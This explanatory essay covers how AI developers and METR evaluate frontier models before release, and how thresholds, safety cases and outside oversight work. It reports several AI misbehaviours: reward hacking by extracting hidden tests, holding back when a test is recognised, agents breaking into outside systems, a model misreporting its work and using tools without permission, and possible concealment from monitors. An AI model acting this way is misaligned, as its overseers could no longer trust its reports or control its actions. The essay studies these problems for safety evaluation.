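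Testers therefore try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which researchers call elicitation. They write better prompts, supply software tools and allow many attempts. They also test versions that refuse less, because a model may be able to do a task it refuses. Anthropic tested how well a "helpful-only" variant of Claude Opus 5.5, with reduced safety training, could run a simulated covert influence campaign. OpenAI gave a "railfree" version of its GPT-5.6 Sol to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

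Besides prompting the model, testers can train it further on examples of the dangerous task, or of similar harmless ones, and test it again. This can reveal an ability that no prompt brought out, and it imitates what a thief could do with stolen weights. It may also help with a model that recognises a test and holds back, although a model that does this skilfully could also hold back during the extra training.

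All of these methods raise the lower limit on a model's best possible score, but none of them sets an upper limit. Suppose a model scores 20% with simple prompts, 35% with good tools and 38% after further training. Somebody may later find a technique that adds another 20 points, even though the shrinking gains suggest that the best possible score is not far above 38%. Nobody could have predicted that jump from the three scores. In *Claude Opus 5*, part of a newsletter that reviews each major release, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that what counts is what a smart user can get out of the model.

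### How long a safety margin lasts

A developer can allow for undiscovered techniques by setting the threshold well below the level it considers dangerous. METR made an argument of this kind about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model released in late 2025. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimated 162 minutes for this model, and put the true value between 75 and 350 minutes. METR had already found that modest further development of a previous model was unlikely to be dangerous, and it judged the new model to be such a step.

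The argument works if the margin is larger than what better elicitation could add. Nobody has measured that amount, so developers have to judge how large the margin should be. The margin also shrinks quickly. About seven months later, METR's standard method gave 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly four times as long, although METR had revised its set of tasks in between. A developer that had left a factor of four between its best model and the danger level would have used it up in that time.

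### Eleven hours, 71 or more than 270

The 11.3-hour figure depends on a scoring rule. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

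| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The figures differ so much because few tasks are long enough to test such a model. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more. Suppose a model solves one of five long tasks honestly, fails another and cheats on the other three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the tester excludes those three tasks, the rate is 50%, based on only two tasks.

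None of the three rules is obviously right for a release decision. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. If a policy had set a threshold at 50 hours, the model would have fallen below it when cheating counted as failure and above it under the other two rules. The developer should choose the rule before seeing the results, and if the aim is to rule out a danger, it should choose the one that gives the highest defensible figure.

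METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, because OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The inference is sensible, but it would fail for a model that departs sharply from the trend, and those are the models it is most important for a safety test to catch.

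### Claude Opus 5.5 and the two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, which concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2, which concerns help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published with the model on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5 against CB-2 by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5.1. It had already decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, because the model's weaknesses would stop it from replacing scarce human experts. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the tests and had not improved on several of those weaknesses. Anthropic therefore concluded that Opus 5.5 also fell short, and applied the biological safeguards it already used for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the versions of its most capable models for general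 use.

A weakness that persists across tests is better evidence than a low score, because it gives a reason why the model fails. But testers have seen the weakness only with their own methods, and a user who knows the subject might correct the model where it goes wrong. Comparing a new model with an earlier one also carries over any mistake in the earlier verdict, which Anthropic describes as uncertain in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anthropic made a similar argument in July, when it compared Claude Opus 5 with Fable 5 in its *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026). A series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last, could cross a threshold without any single comparison revealing it.

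Anthropic has also changed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the test for novel weapons used to be whether a model could significantly help people who wanted to make them, and is now whether it can substitute for scarce, world-leading experts. Mowshowitz calls the new threshold strictly harder to pass and so a weakening of the policy. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still placed it below CB-2. The new wording may be justified, since a threshold that every capable model crosses doesn't help anyone choose safeguards. But a developer that redefines a threshold as its models approach it changes the requirement as well as the evidence. Levy and Perl feared something similar when they asked for a public authority to fix the standard before testing.

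Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far in Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). But when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards used in service, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic set its cyber filters with a temporarily wider margin, which blocks more harmless requests, while it works on making them more accurate. It judged the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, to be "low", compared with "very low" for Fable 5 two months earlier.

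### A threshold inside the margin of error

Anthropic has another threshold for models that speed up AI research. In the Opus 5.5 card, the company reported that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

On 5 November METR published a much deeper investigation, based on work with Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that share very uncertain.

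If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to 1.8. The same calculation at the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.6. Because a threshold of 2 lies between them, the evidence does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has, based on METR's report and the wording of Anthropic's policy, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised the company's own analysis of where it stands against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

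The measured acceleration also depends on which models the analyst counts. Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 in the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR's equivalent figure was 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider who tested only public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this judgement on expert opinion and a few days of tests. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

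In July, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the break-in and the early results on Astra as the company's two reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. The model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws while taking the new test. Working with experts, it also took control of a computer when its well-protected browser opened a file,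 and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account.

These results are convincing because a lower limit is enough to show that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards would prevent both misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model, which was harder.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, so the release also depends on filters, account monitoring, and limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI was still running another round of attacks on its safeguards when it published the figures.

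To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and gave the model an opportunity to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra's result supports a limit on its failure rate only in situations like those tested.

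Clean records of this kind are also hard to interpret. METR found some reassurance in GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. Astra's result could come from better training or, less probably, from better concealment, and the test alone isn't enough to tell which.

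OpenAI judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm and released the model. While the model runs, classifiers check its reasoning and actions and can stop a task. They resemble the monitor in a Simplex design, but OpenAI has no proof that they catch every dangerous action. Like any other learned component, the classifiers have a measured error rate, and OpenAI warns that they will sometimes stop legitimate work.

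### The model that OpenAI did not release

Four weeks later OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model was more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

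*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking for permission, at times using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI decided to work on the safety of later models instead of releasing this one.

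Measurement is most useful in a case like this, because refusing to release a model requires only evidence that it misbehaves, which a test can supply directly. The case also shows why a model's record should not be carried over to the next version. OpenAI had described Astra as its most aligned model to date and praised in particular how well it stayed within its authorised scope, but Astra's successor failed partly on that property.

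### Decisions before training

A release test comes too late for some dangers, because a model can do harm inside the company that is training it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed the start of training from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Johnson (2026) adds in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

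News reports disagree about how much Anthropic has held back. Mathur describes a delay in training, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. The Scripps report also describes a new 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained model for research on later ones. The wait works like the small first stage of a public release, but it protects the company's own research.

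### What a safety case adds

A safety case is an argument for why a system is safe enough, which test results alone don't provide. In a common format, which Lee and colleagues also use, the developer breaks the main claim into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why that evidence supports it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much of this structure. It makes eight claims to support its conclusion that harm from misaligned models is unlikely, including that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities and that a severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, for example if the models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Readers who doubt the conclusion can see which claim to dispute, which they could not do with a list of test scores.

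Such an argument can still make weak evidence look strong. Anthropic gives four grounds for thinking that it has not missed a severe misalignment, including experience with earlier models and its own tests of the current ones. If each ground had a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all four were wrong would be only 0.16%. But if a single cause could make them all wrong, such as models behaving well whenever they notice a test, that chance could be as high as 20%. Shared causes of error also invalidated the calculation for separately written programs that vote.

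Safety engineers have more basic objections. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares recent safety cases for AI with those in nuclear power, aviation and defence, the fields from which AI researchers borrowed the idea. It finds that most of the AI cases begin when the model is finished, and the developer then argues that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe through decisions throughout its design, and testing is one step among many.

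They also find gaps in the arguments. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests on test evidence, with no argument to connect the two. That argument should address the difference between a lower and an upper limit on the system's ability. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision the company has already made. If AI researchers leave out the methods that made safety cases useful in other industries, the record of safety cases in those industries is no longer a reason to adopt them for AI.

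The criticism about timing is right, and practice may be moving toward earlier safety cases. OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers should have to make a safety case before continuing a training run. But the comparison with engines is limited, because an engineer knows which design decisions make a blade less likely to break. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a model's abilities after training it, and nobody can yet show that a particular choice in training reliably prevents deception. A safety case that starts earlier would record better decisions, but developers would still need tests to find out whether those decisions had worked.

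### Who checks the developer

Outside evaluators work on terms that the developer largely sets. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary before METR approved the final text. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment or verify whether the model met any particular threshold. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. This requirement did not lead METR to change its conclusions, but METR cautioned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

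The November investigation went much further, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. McCandlish defended the removal on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a real danger, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement where the evidence is missing.

An evaluator may also test a different configuration from the one the public gets. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around all the model's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

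Governments have some power to restrict models. The Decoder reported in the summer of 2026 that the US government was blocking Anthropic's Mythos 5. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before release, so these powers mostly apply once people are using the model. Amodei has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and for regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial release.

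### Whether measurement can justify a release

Supporters of basing release on measured behaviour can point to tests that led OpenAI to delay Astra and hold back its successor, and that gave Anthropic a reason to add biological safeguards to several models. No proof is available to replace these tests, and waiting for one would mean refusing every capable model. Refusal would also prevent defenders from using a model like Astra to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei as arguing that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

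Critics reply that when one failure would be a catastrophe, the tests cannot show that a model is safe enough to release. Showing this requires an upper limit on what the model can do and on how often its safeguards fail, and the required failure rate is far too low to measure. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz complains that the models now pass all of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company is relying on impressions. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, accepts that GPT-5.5 might be perfectly safe but objects that a private company is judging the safety of its own model.

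For harms that are frequent, visible and correctable, a developer can measure the failure rate, release the model in stages and withdraw a bad version. When the possible harm is a catastrophe, tests can give good reasons to withhold a model but only weak reasons to release it. As in Bishop and colleagues' aircraft example, an assessor's small doubt about the safety argument can outweigh the risk that the argument allows for. Another thousand passed tests of the same kind would hardly reduce that doubt, because it is about whether such tests reveal the danger at all.

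A developer that releases such a model is choosing the first of the options Littlewood and Strigini considered honest, which is to deploy it and state openly that confidence is limited. Anthropic and OpenAI do state many of their doubts. But most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no say in the decision. Measurement can't settle whether they should accept the risk, and a company that profits from the release is poorly placed to decide for them.
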